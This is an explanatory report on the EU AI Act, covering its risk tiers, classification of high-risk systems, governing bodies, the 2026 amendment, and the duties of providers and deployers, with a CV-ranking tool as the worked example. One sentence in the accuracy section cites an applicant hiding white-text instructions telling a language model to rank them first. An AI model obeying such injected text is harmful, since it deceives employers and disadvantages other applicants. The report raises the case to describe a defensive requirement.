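# The EU AI Act: duties for high-risk and general-purpose AI, and the role of expert bodies

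## What the AI Act is, who applies it and when

The Artificial Intelligence Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It places duties on the companies and public bodies that make or use AI systems, with stricter duties for riskier uses. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and bases the duties on what the model can do. As an EU regulation, the Act binds directly in all 27 member states. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts start to apply on different dates, and a 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

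The European Union adopted the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) partly to protect its single market. Some member states had begun to explore AI rules of their own, and according to the Act's recitals (its explanatory preamble), diverging national rules could have split that market. The Act therefore stops member states from imposing their own restrictions on AI systems unless it explicitly authorises them to do so. It is also meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. *AI Act*, an overview by the European Commission, the EU's executive, gives the example of a person refused a job or a benefit, who may struggle to show unfair treatment because nobody can tell why the AI system decided as it did.

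The Commission proposed the law in 2021. European Sources Online, a database on EU affairs, gives the dates of the steps that followed. The Council, where national governments sit, settled its position on 6 December 2022, and the European Parliament did so on 14 June 2023. The two reached a deal on 9 December 2023, approved the text in March and May 2024, signed it on 13 June and published it on 12 July. ChatGPT came out a week before the Council settled its position. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research-service briefing last updated in October 2026, notes that the Council and the Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models.

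### The product-safety model

The Act's method comes from the New Legislative Framework, a set of EU laws that govern how goods such as toys and lifts reach the market. Lawmakers write the requirements in general terms, for example that a high-risk AI system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The Commission then asks the European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards that turn such phrases into tests and procedures. Once the Commission cites one of these harmonised standards in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity. Regulators must assume that its product meets the requirements the standard covers, until someone shows otherwise.

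Before a product is sold, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the requirements. The maker often does this itself, but in some cases it must use a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated to do these assessments. The maker then affixes the CE marking, the sign of conformity also found on chargers and toys, and may sell the product across the EU. National regulators enforce the rules once the product is on the market.

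Harmonised standards are voluntary. But a company that does not follow one must decide for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means and be ready to defend its decision, so in practice the scheme depends heavily on these standards, and most of those for AI do not exist yet. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and according to the European Parliament's briefing, only one standard, on quality management, had been published as of October 2026.

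The approach the Act takes from product safety law also suits some harms better than others. Engineers have long experience of testing whether a component fails under load, but whether a recruitment tool treats applicants fairly is partly a legal and political judgement. The Act applies the same procedure to both questions.

### Four tiers for systems, a separate track for models

For AI systems the Act has four tiers: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and everything else.

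The AI Act prohibits nine practices. These include harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, predicting whether an individual will commit a crime, and scraping the internet or camera footage to build face databases. The Act also bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, using biometric data to sort people by protected traits, and live facial recognition by police in public places. Some of these prohibitions have exceptions. The ninth, new in 2026, bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It covers purpose-built "nudification" apps and systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards against it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

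Most of the Act's system-level duties apply to high-risk systems. A system is classed as high-risk either because it is a safety part of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a surgical robot, or because it has a listed sensitive use, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. The precise test has further conditions and exceptions.

Transparency duties are lighter. Providers must build chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, and must put machine-readable marks in synthetic text, images, audio and video. Those who publish deepfakes, or AI-written text on matters of public interest, must generally disclose that AI was used. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

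The Act imposes almost no duties for all other AI systems, which according to the Commission include most AI systems. One light duty applies to every tier. Organisations that make or use AI must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it. Until July 2026, they had to *ensure* that staff understood it sufficiently.

An AI system's tier depends on how it is used, so one technology can fall into several tiers. Emotion recognition is the clearest example. An employer may not use it on staff. A shop may use it on customers, but the system then counts as high-risk, and the shop must also tell the people it scans. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a shop whose cameras read customers' faces to choose which advertisements to show them. The shop has had to post a notice since August 2026, and the high-risk duties will apply from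 December 2027.

General-purpose models fit this scheme poorly because the tiers depend on what a system is for. The high-risk rules repeatedly refer to a system's "intended purpose", the use the provider specifies in its instructions and sales material. A model that can draft contracts, write code and tutor children has no single intended purpose. The chapter added during the negotiations therefore attaches duties to the model itself, regardless of what is later built with it. All providers of general-purpose models have a basic set of duties, and providers of the most capable models, those with systemic risk, have more. Models do not need a conformity assessment before release. The Commission has not requested harmonised standards for models and points providers to a voluntary Code of Practice, which does not give a presumption of conformity.

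### Providers, deployers and firms outside the EU

Suppose one company trains a large language model and sells access to it. A software firm uses the model to build a customer-service chatbot, which it sells under its own name to a bank. The bank puts the chatbot on its website.

The language model is a general-purpose AI model, and the company that trained it is the model's provider. The chatbot is an AI system because it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", as the definition in *Article 3* of the Act requires. A lending tool that learned from past loans would also qualify, but not software that only executes rules written by people, such as a spreadsheet with a fixed lending formula. The software firm is the chatbot's provider because it developed the system and put its own name on it. The bank is the deployer because it uses the chatbot under its own authority.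 The customer who types a question at home is neither, because private use does not make anyone a deployer.

So duties can apply to both the model and the system, and fall on different firms, as the law firm CMS stresses in *General-purpose AI models*. One firm can also hold several roles. If the company that trained the model sells its own chatbot, it is the provider of both, and if the bank develops its chatbot in-house, it is both provider and deployer. The risk tier can change while the underlying model stays the same. If the software firm sells a version that ranks job applicants, that version is a high-risk system.

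The Act also applies to some firms outside the EU. Under Article 2, which sets its scope, providers have duties if they place a system or a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Deployers have duties if they are located in the EU. Providers and deployers abroad also have duties if people in the EU use their system's output, even if they sell nothing there. For example, a Canadian firm that uses AI to screen CVs for a hospital in Lyon has to comply.

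The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or to systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Systems released under free and open-source licences are exempt unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to the transparency duties.

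### The bodies that apply the Act

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models and, since the 2026 amendment, some AI systems. National authorities, above all the market surveillance authority that each member state names, enforce the Act for most other AI systems. The AI Board, made up of member state representatives, coordinates those authorities and advises the Commission. The Scientific Panel consists of up to 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office and can warn it of risks from general-purpose models. Industry, civil society and academia advise the Commission and the Board through the Advisory Forum.

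Only the AI Office and the national authorities can investigate and penalise a company under the Act. In the chatbot example, the AI Office supervises the language model, and a national authority supervises the software firm's chatbot and the bank's use of it. But if the company that trained the model sells its own chatbot, the AI Office supervises that chatbot too. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) rewrote Article 75, which now gives the Office exclusive authority where the same corporate group made both the model and the system, and over AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Member states kept several fields for their own regulators, including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing and the courts.

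The whole structure was due by 2 August 2025 but was set up late. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which national contact point would handle market surveillance, according to a parliamentary briefing that Gao cites. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Advisory Forum elected its two co-chairs at its second meeting, on 16 November 2026.

### The calendar

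The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, except for the earlier deadlines, which come from a comparison by the law firm Cooley, and the date for older models, which comes from Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*.

| Date | What starts or falls due | Moved by the 2026 amendment? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy duty, first eight prohibitions | No |
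| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models; deadline for EU bodies, national authorities and national penalty rules | No |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules on models, prohibitions, transparency and literacy | No |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on non-consensual sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking by generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | Yes: the ban is new, and the marking deadline for these older systems was 2 August 2026 |
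| 2 August 2027 | At least one regulatory sandbox (a supervised test environment) open to each member state's developers; compliance of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 | Sandboxes: yes, from 2 August 2026. Older models: no |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the listed uses | Yes, from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | Yes, from 2 August 2027 |

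For a year, the rules on models bound companies but the AI Office could not enforce them. That year ended on 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines.

According to the signed text of the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the European Parliament adopted its position on the amendment on 16 June 2026, and the Council took its decision on 29 June. Secondary sources differ on the adoption date, with the Parliament's briefing giving 29 May and Cooley giving 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July and was published in the Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules for listed uses would have begun to apply. The stated reasons for postponing those rules were that the standards and the national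 authorities were late.

The postponement also exempts more systems, because the high-risk rules do not cover systems already on the market when they start to apply, unless the design changes significantly after that. Cooley reads this exemption as applying by type and model, so a company may keep selling new copies of an old design. A recruitment tool launched in autumn 2027 would have had to comply under the original dates, but under the new ones it can stay outside the high-risk duties as long as its design does not change significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed, a deadline already in the 2024 text.

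## How an AI system is classed as high-risk

Article 6 of the Act sets the test for both kinds of high-risk system: those in regulated products (the product route) and those with a sensitive use listed in Annex III (the listed-use route). A provider can work through the article as a series of questions:

1. Does a product law listed in Annex I cover the system, either as a product in its own right or as a safety component of one, and must that product undergo an outside conformity assessment? If both are true, the system is high-risk.
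2. If not, does the provider intend the system for a use listed in Annex III? If it does not, the system is not high-risk.
3. If the use is on the list, does the system profile people? If it does, it is high-risk.
4. If it does not profile anyone, does one of four exemptions apply? The provider may then treat the system as not high-risk, but must document its reasons and register the system.

Providers decide for themselves whether their systems are high-risk. Market surveillance authorities can check these decisions and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

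Most of the worked examples available so far come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The original deadline was 2 February, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, gives the end of 2026 as the expected date for the final version, which does not appear to have come out by early December.

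### The product route

Annex I lists EU laws in two sections. Section A now has eleven, covering goods such as toys, lifts, medical devices, radio equipment and gas appliances. Section B deals mainly with transport, including cars, trains and aircraft. An AI system can be high-risk under either section, but the source of its duties depends on which one applies. For Section A products, the AI Act's requirements apply directly, alongside the product law. For Section B products, almost none of the Act applies directly, and the requirements are meant to be introduced through each sector's own rules. The maker of an AI system that controls lift doors must therefore comply with the AI Act itself, while the maker of one that helps fly an aircraft follows aviation law.

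In 2026 the European Union moved machinery from Section A to Section B because of possible overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. A camera system that stops a factory robot when someone walks into its cell can still be high-risk, but the Machinery Regulation will set out its maker's duties. The Commission must add those duties by delegated act, at a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. If the Commission is late, such systems will be classed as high-risk before the Machinery Regulation contains the matching duties.

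By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also specify by delegated act where a law covering Section A products protects people at least as well as the AI Act does, so that the overlapping AI Act requirement can be limited.

**Safety components.** A component qualifies if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. The 2024 text included both tests but did not explain what a "safety function" was. The 2026 amendment explained the term and excluded systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.

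Under the next paragraph of the amended article, the exclusion does not cover any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission gives the example of household gas appliances. An AI system that adjusts combustion to save energy has no safety purpose, but it is a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. A system that only schedules the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because the worst outcome is a cold house or a higher bill.

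A provider has much more control over the function test, which depends on what it writes in its instructions and sales material, than over the failure test, which depends on how the product is built. A lift company may intend its door software only to move people efficiently, but the software can still meet the failure test because a door that closes on a passenger can injure them. The Commission applies the same reasoning to lane assistance marketed as a driving comfort and to software that decides where a farm machine sprays chemicals. A music recommender in a connected toy meets neither test. Most smart home appliances also meet neither, though smart locks and child locks may be exceptions.

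The Commission wrote these examples before the amendment and quoted the old definition. But the Commission already interpreted "safety function" much as the new text defines it, so the examples probably still hold.

Being a safety component makes an AI system high-risk only if the product it belongs to must also undergo a third-party conformity assessment. Some product laws, including the one on toys, let certain manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. The Commission still counts these products as meeting the condition, because the manufacturer chooses the procedure and that choice should not change the risk class.

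The Commission treats a product as "required" to undergo an outside assessment even if its maker may lawfully do without one. One could object that this is not what "required" means, but the Commission has the stronger argument. A recital in the 2025 toy safety regulation explicitly adopts its reading. The amended Article 43 also sets conditions for makers of high-risk products who use the self-assessment option, which would be pointless if products with that option were never high-risk. The amendment does exclude products that need an outside assessment solely for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

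### The listed uses

Annex III lists specific high-risk uses in eight areas. The list is exhaustive, so other uses in those areas are not high-risk under the Annex. The European Commission can change the list by delegated act. The table pairs one listed use from each area with a similar unlisted use. Most of the pairs draw on examples from the Commission.

| Area | A listed use | A similar use outside the list |
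|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Matching faces in CCTV recordings against a police database | Comparing a traveller's face with the photo in their passport |
| Critical infrastructure | Serving as a safety component in a water supply | Protecting the supply solely against cyberattacks |
| Education | Watching for cheating during an exam | Checking homework for plagiarism |
| Employment | Choosing which social media users see a job advertisement | Helping a candidate tailor their own CV |
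| Essential services | Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Scoring a company's creditworthiness from its accounts |
| Law enforcement | Assessing for the police how reliable a piece of evidence is | Detecting money laundering so that an accounting firm can meet its own legal duties |
| Migration and borders | Identifying people at a border | Verifying travel documents |
| Justice and democracy | Influencing how people vote | Planning the logistics of a political campaign |

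A place on the list does not make a use lawful. Data protection law, for instance, may still forbid it.

Having a human take the final decision does not by itself keep a system out of the high-risk class. The Commission argues that human involvement does not change what the system is for, and that human oversight cannot be grounds for exemption because it is already required for high-risk systems. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's own task is minor.

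### Intended purpose and general-purpose systems

Under the listed-use route, a system's classification depends on its intended purpose, which the provider must decide before the system goes on the market. Whether anyone later uses the system for that purpose does not affect the classification.

The European Commission makes the provider responsible for excluding high-risk uses of a general assistant, which has no single intended purpose. If the provider presents the system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. For example, forbidding use in hiring in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising features a satisfied HR manager.

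This reading stretches the text. The Act defines intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies, and deals with reasonably foreseeable misuse in a separate definition. The Commission in effect treats a listed use as specified unless the provider excludes it. Its apparent aim is to stop a provider from avoiding every high-risk duty by marketing an assistant for "any office task" and never mentioning a listed use. But many general chatbots could then become high-risk by default unless their providers rule out the listed uses clearly and in all their materials. The Court of Justice might not accept this reading.

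If the provider rules out hiring but an employer adapts the chatbot to rank applicants anyway, the employer takes on the provider's duties. Article 25 applies this rule to anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. It is less clear whether merely pasting CVs into the chat window counts as such a change, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on the article. The original provider normally has to give the new one documentation and technical access. If it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, it avoids this obligation as well as the high-risk duties.

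### The four exemptions

Article 6(3) lets a provider take a system out of the high-risk class even though its use is on the list. The exemptions do not apply to the product route. Any one of them is enough:

- **A narrow procedural task.** The system sorts school applications by the grade applied for, say, or detects duplicate documents in a visa file. It may not label documents "useful" or "less useful", because that is already a judgement.
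- **Improving the result of a completed human activity.** A system may polish a text or flag contradictions in a finished decision. It may not propose a substantially different result.
- **Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them.** A school might check whether a teacher's grading has become inconsistent. The system may prompt a person to look again, but may not replace or influence the earlier assessment without proper human review.
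- **A preparatory task.** A system may find the legal provisions relevant to a benefit claim. It may not evaluate the claim or recommend an outcome.

All four conditions are meant to cover systems that do not materially influence the decision. The European Commission wants providers to read the exemptions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. But it does not require a separate assessment of harm, so a system that meets one of the conditions can be exempt even if some risk remains.

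The Commission does not always keep to its own narrow reading. In one of its examples, a human supervisor suspects a student of cheating in an online exam and uses an AI system to check. The system analyses the student's keystrokes and mouse movements and produces a report that the behaviour is consistent with cheating. The Commission would exempt this system as one that improves a completed human activity. Yet the report may lead to a formal investigation, and the Commission states elsewhere in the draft that an improvement must not change the legal position of the person concerned. The system also evaluates an individual's behaviour, which looks a lot like profiling.

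**Profiling.** A system for a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it would otherwise be exempt. The rule applies only to listed uses, so a shop's system that profiles customers to recommend shoes is not high-risk on that basis. The Act uses the definition in EU data protection law, under which profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. Simply grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve predicting or judging anything about them.

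The rule can class two nearly identical tools differently. A system that audits a company's past hiring decisions for bias using anonymised records can be exempt. If it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who held the interviews, it loses the exemption because it is profiling them.

A provider that claims an exemption must write down its assessment before the system goes on the market. According to the Commission, the assessment should describe the intended purpose, explain why the use is on the list, state which exemption applies and why, and explain why the system does not profile anyone. National authorities can ask to see it.

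The provider must also enter the system in a public EU database. The 2026 amendment removed two items from this entry, a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and the list of member states where the system is on sale. The European Union justified the cut as a way to lower costs while keeping the systems traceable. Outsiders will still see which exemption a provider relies on, but not why the provider thinks it applies. That makes it harder for a journalist or a rejected job applicant to spot a bad claim, and leaves more of the checking to the authorities.

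### Ranking CVs and reformatting them

For example, a software firm might sell two tools to employers. The ranker compares CVs with a job description and gives the recruiter a list of the top five. The converter turns CVs in many file formats into one standard layout. Both tools handle the same documents for the same recruiters, who make every hiring decision themselves.

The ranker is high-risk. Annex III lists systems for recruitment or selection, in particular those that filter applications or evaluate candidates, and the European Commission gives almost exactly this tool as an example. Recruiters may override the ranking, but it is still a primary input to their decision. None of the exemptions fits, because a score is a judgement about the candidate. The profiling rule would very likely make the ranker high-risk too, since it uses personal data to assess how well someone would do a job.

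The converter may be exempt from high-risk classification. The Commission lists format conversion as a preparatory task in one passage and as a narrow procedural task in another, but either category is enough for an exemption. The firm still has to document its assessment and register the tool.

The classification depends on whether the output contains a judgement about the candidate and whether it affects who gets considered. If the firm adds a "high fit" label to the converted CVs, the converter becomes high-risk. It should also become high-risk if it drops applicants whose experience does not match the job description. It can sort degrees into standard categories without becoming high-risk, as long as it gives them no weight. A tool that checks a lawyer's bar membership against the official register can also be exempt, because it returns only "confirmed" or "not confirmed" and staff follow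 up any problem.

The Commission treats software that writes job descriptions as high-risk if it chooses the qualifications itself, because it then helps determine who can apply. The software can be exempt if a recruiter has already set the tasks and qualifications and it only puts them into words.

Exempt systems are sometimes hard to distinguish from high-risk ones. The Commission would exempt a system that organises CVs in a database for recruiters to search, but not one that takes a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience, searches CV databases and websites, and produces a shortlist. However, a recruiter who types "five years of Java" into the exempt database also gets a list of names, and if the database puts the best matches first, it is hard to see how the two systems differ.

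Classification also depends on who controls the tool. If a jobseeker uses an AI system to rank vacancies and only the jobseeker sees the results, the system falls outside the high-risk list and needs no registration. A similar system is high-risk when an employment agency uses it to match jobseekers with vacancies.

### Agents and combined systems

A firm could try to avoid the rules by splitting the ranker into small parts that each look procedural. One part would convert the CVs, another would extract the skills, and another would count how many match the job description. The European Commission prevents this by treating AI systems that work together towards a listed use as a single system. If their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, the whole system is high-risk, even if some parts could have been exempt on their own.

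The same approach applies to AI agents, which carry out a task through a chain of actions. An agent that collects applications, reads them and drafts a shortlist is high-risk as a whole, even if each step is harmless on its own.

A component can keep its exemption if it is genuinely separable and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. Read strictly, this test could deny the exemption even to the converter. If the firm sold it as a separate product, a customer could feed the converted CVs into another company's ranker. The converter's provider may not know this, and the draft does not settle whether the converter would lose its exemption.

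The draft is also inconsistent about agents. The passage on combined systems treats linked actions as one high-risk system only if together they serve a listed use. A later passage on the exemptions omits that condition. Its literal wording would deny an exemption to any component of an agentic system, even a scheduling tool that has no influence on who gets hired. This may be a drafting error, since the later passage refers back to a paragraph on a different subject. But the choice between the two versions in the final guidelines matters for companies that build agents from many small tools.

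## What makers and users of high-risk systems must do

From 2 December 2027, a software firm that sells a tool for ranking job applicants will have to design it to meet a list of requirements, check that it does, register it in an EU database and keep monitoring it after the sale. The employer that uses the tool will have fewer duties, mostly about supervising it and telling people about it. Most of these duties are in Articles 8 to 27 of the Act, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives their amended wording. The same articles cover surgical robots and exam-scoring software, so their wording is general, and the firm has to work out for itself much of what they mean for its tool.

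### Designing the ranker

The firm begins with risk management, which under Article 9 continues for as long as the system is in use. It must list the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. For a tool that ranks job applicants, the obvious risk is discrimination. For instance, it might mark people down for career breaks, which would mostly affect women. The firm must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter rejecting everyone below the top five without opening their CVs. It must then remove the risks through design as far as is technically feasible, mitigate those it cannot eliminate, and give employers the information and, where appropriate, the training to handle the rest.

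Before selling the ranker, the firm must test it against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". Article 9 does not specify who judges, or how large a gap between men's and women's scores would be acceptable. In practice the firm decides, at least until the technical standards arrive. The article covers only risks that the firm can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so the firm does not have to fix discrimination that comes from an employer's own hiring policy.

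Under Article 10, the data for training and testing the ranker must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. If the firm trains the ranker on ten years of hiring decisions, it must state its assumptions about what those data measure. Past decisions measure whom recruiters chose, not who would have done the job well. The data must also suit the place where employers will use the tool, because a ranker trained on American CVs may misread German vocational qualifications. The firm must examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them.

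This is harder if the ranker runs on a language model that another company trained, because the firm may know little about that model's training data. Where a system involves no training of AI models, only the test data have to meet the criteria. A firm that only writes prompts for a bought-in model seems to have a weak claim to this lighter rule, because its ranker still depends on a trained model and Article 10 is not expressly limited to models that the provider trained itself.

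The firm must also write technical documentation that shows how the ranker meets each requirement, and keep it available to the authorities for ten years after the ranker goes on the market. The ranker must log events automatically. A sensible log would include the job description, the version of the tool, the scores and any change the recruiter made, but the Act prescribes the contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that pick out faces in a crowd. The firm and the employer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it, so an applicant who first suspects discrimination after eight months may find the logs gone.

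The instructions for use must describe the ranker's purpose and accuracy, what could make it less accurate, and how employers are to interpret and oversee its output. They must also include its performance for specific groups "when appropriate", which seems to always be the case for a hiring tool.

### Accuracy and human oversight

Article 15, reproduced in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and its provider to declare that level in the instructions. A firm that makes a system for ranking job applicants has no agreed right answer to measure against. It could count how often the system agrees with experienced recruiters, but this would give a higher score to a system that copied their prejudices. It could look at how well people later did in the job, but it would have no such data on the people who were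 turned away. The Act leaves the choice of metric to the firm, although the Commission is supposed to encourage the development of benchmarks.

If the ranker keeps learning from the candidates whom recruiters invite, the firm has to deal with feedback loops. Recruiters mostly invite people whom the tool has ranked highly, so the tool would be learning from its own earlier output. The ranker must also withstand manipulation, such as when an applicant hides an instruction to the language model to rank them first in white text on a white background. A ranker that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

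Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something goes wrong, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. A recruiter who sees only five names cannot correct the exclusion of the sixth, so a button for overriding the ranking would not be enough. The firm could also let recruiters open the full list, show what each score is based on, and mix in some lower-ranked candidates for comparison. The Act does not prescribe any of these measures. It is much more specific about remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though police and border authorities may be exempt.

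### Using sensitive data to find bias

To learn whether the ranker disadvantages disabled applicants or those from ethnic minorities, the firm needs to know who they are. EU data protection law generally forbids the processing of such "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, though not sex or age. Article 4a, which the European Union added in 2026 to replace a paragraph of Article 10, allows it where it is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias. The firm must meet six conditions:

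- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- It limits re-use of the data and protects them with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
- It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people see the data.
- It does not pass the data to other parties or let them have access.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
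- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The old paragraph covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a also covers deployers of those systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, but it does not require any of these to look for bias. An employer can therefore check whether the ranker treats its disabled applicants fairly. But on a strict reading of the fourth condition, the employer could not send the data to the ranker's maker, the company able to fix the problem. The deletion rule is also awkward, because an update can bring a bias back and the firm would then have to collect the data again.

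Article 4a already applies. The stated purpose is to let providers test for bias while they prepare for the high-risk rules.

### Assessment, CE mark and registration

Before the first sale, the firm needs a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for areas such as design, testing, data management, incident reporting and managers' responsibilities. The only harmonised standard published by October 2026 covers quality management.

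The firm then carries out the conformity assessment itself. Under the text from the Council of the EU (2024), it checks its quality management system against Article 17 and its technical documentation against the requirements for the system. It also checks that its design process and planned monitoring for the ranker match the documentation. No outside body reviews the ranker before it goes on sale. This procedure applies to seven of the eight listed areas of use, whether or not the provider follows harmonised standards.

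Biometric systems are the exception, because their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or "common specifications", which the Commission can write as a substitute. Otherwise they must go to a notified body, which examines the documentation and the quality management system and can test the product. Since most of the standards do not exist yet, the maker of an emotion recognition system would need a notified body today.

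Emotion recognition in a shop can need an outside check, while a tool that decides who gets a job interview does not. According to the Act's recitals, professional certifiers have their experience in product safety, so outside assessment of other systems should be limited at first. The Commission can later extend it to the remaining listed uses by delegated act.

AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the relevant product law, with the AI Act's requirements added. This also applies to a system that is both part of such a product and on the list of sensitive uses. Where a product law lets manufacturers assess their own products, the amended Article 43 allows this for products with high-risk AI only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications for all the AI requirements. The same paragraph adds that a manufacturer does not have to use a notified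 body merely because its product contains high-risk AI. The two rules do not conflict if the AI standards are ready by August 2028. If they are not, a toy maker that could assess an ordinary toy itself will need a notified body for one with a high-risk AI component.

There may also be too few notified bodies. Those already approved under the product laws can temporarily assess AI requirements, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to a recital, this power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the rules for products begin to apply. A body whose application is still pending at that point may be unable to issue certificates.

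Once the ranker has passed its assessment, the firm signs an EU declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and registers itself and the ranker in the EU database. The public entry includes the intended purpose, a short description of the data and logic, the declaration and the instructions for use. A rejected applicant who knows which tool the employer used can look up its declared accuracy there. A firm outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. Importers and distributors must check that the product has the paperwork and the CE marking before they pass it on.

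The firm must repeat the assessment if it makes a "substantial modification", which is a change that it did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. For example, a ranker that retrains every quarter within limits described in the original documentation does not need a new assessment each time.

### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72 requires the firm to collect and analyse data on how the ranker performs after the sale, following a plan that is part of the technical documentation. The 2024 text would have made the Commission's template for this plan binding. The amended text requires only guidance with a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duty applies to listed uses. If the firm has reason to believe the ranker breaks the rules, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the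 ranker and, where applicable, tell the employers that use it.

Article 73 sets separate deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report the incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused it, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did, and normally no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A provider that lacks some of the facts by the deadline may send an incomplete report first.

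Reports go to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. If the ranker's maker also developed the underlying model, the reports go to the AI Office, which passes the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its representative is located.

The most likely serious incident for a ranker is unlawful discrimination, and the reporting deadlines are hard to apply to it. When a robot injures someone, the provider usually knows which day it learned of the injury. A bias against older applicants may only become visible in several months of statistics, and Article 73 does not settle whether the firm becomes aware of it when the first unusual figure appears or when a full analysis confirms it. This uncertainty gives firms a reason to delay the analysis, although a firm that avoids looking for bias would be neglecting its monitoring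 duty.

### The employer's duties

An employer that uses the ranker must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior recruiter who needs a manager's approval to depart from the ranking probably lacks that authority. If the employer controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor how the tool works. If it has reason to think proper use may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the tool and inform the provider or distributor and the authority. If it identifies a serious incident, it must tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

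The employer must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them. Article 26 does not specify when, or in how much detail, so a line in the job advertisement may be enough. If the employer also wants to use the ranker for internal promotions, it must first inform the affected staff and their representatives. Public authorities must also register their use of a system, and may not use one that its provider has not registered.

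**The fundamental rights impact assessment.** Some deployers must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. Under Article 27, this duty covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, for all listed high-risk uses except critical infrastructure. It also covers anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A public hospital that uses AI to rank applicants for nursing posts must do the assessment, but a supermarket chain that uses the same tool for hiring does not have to, even if it receives far more applications.

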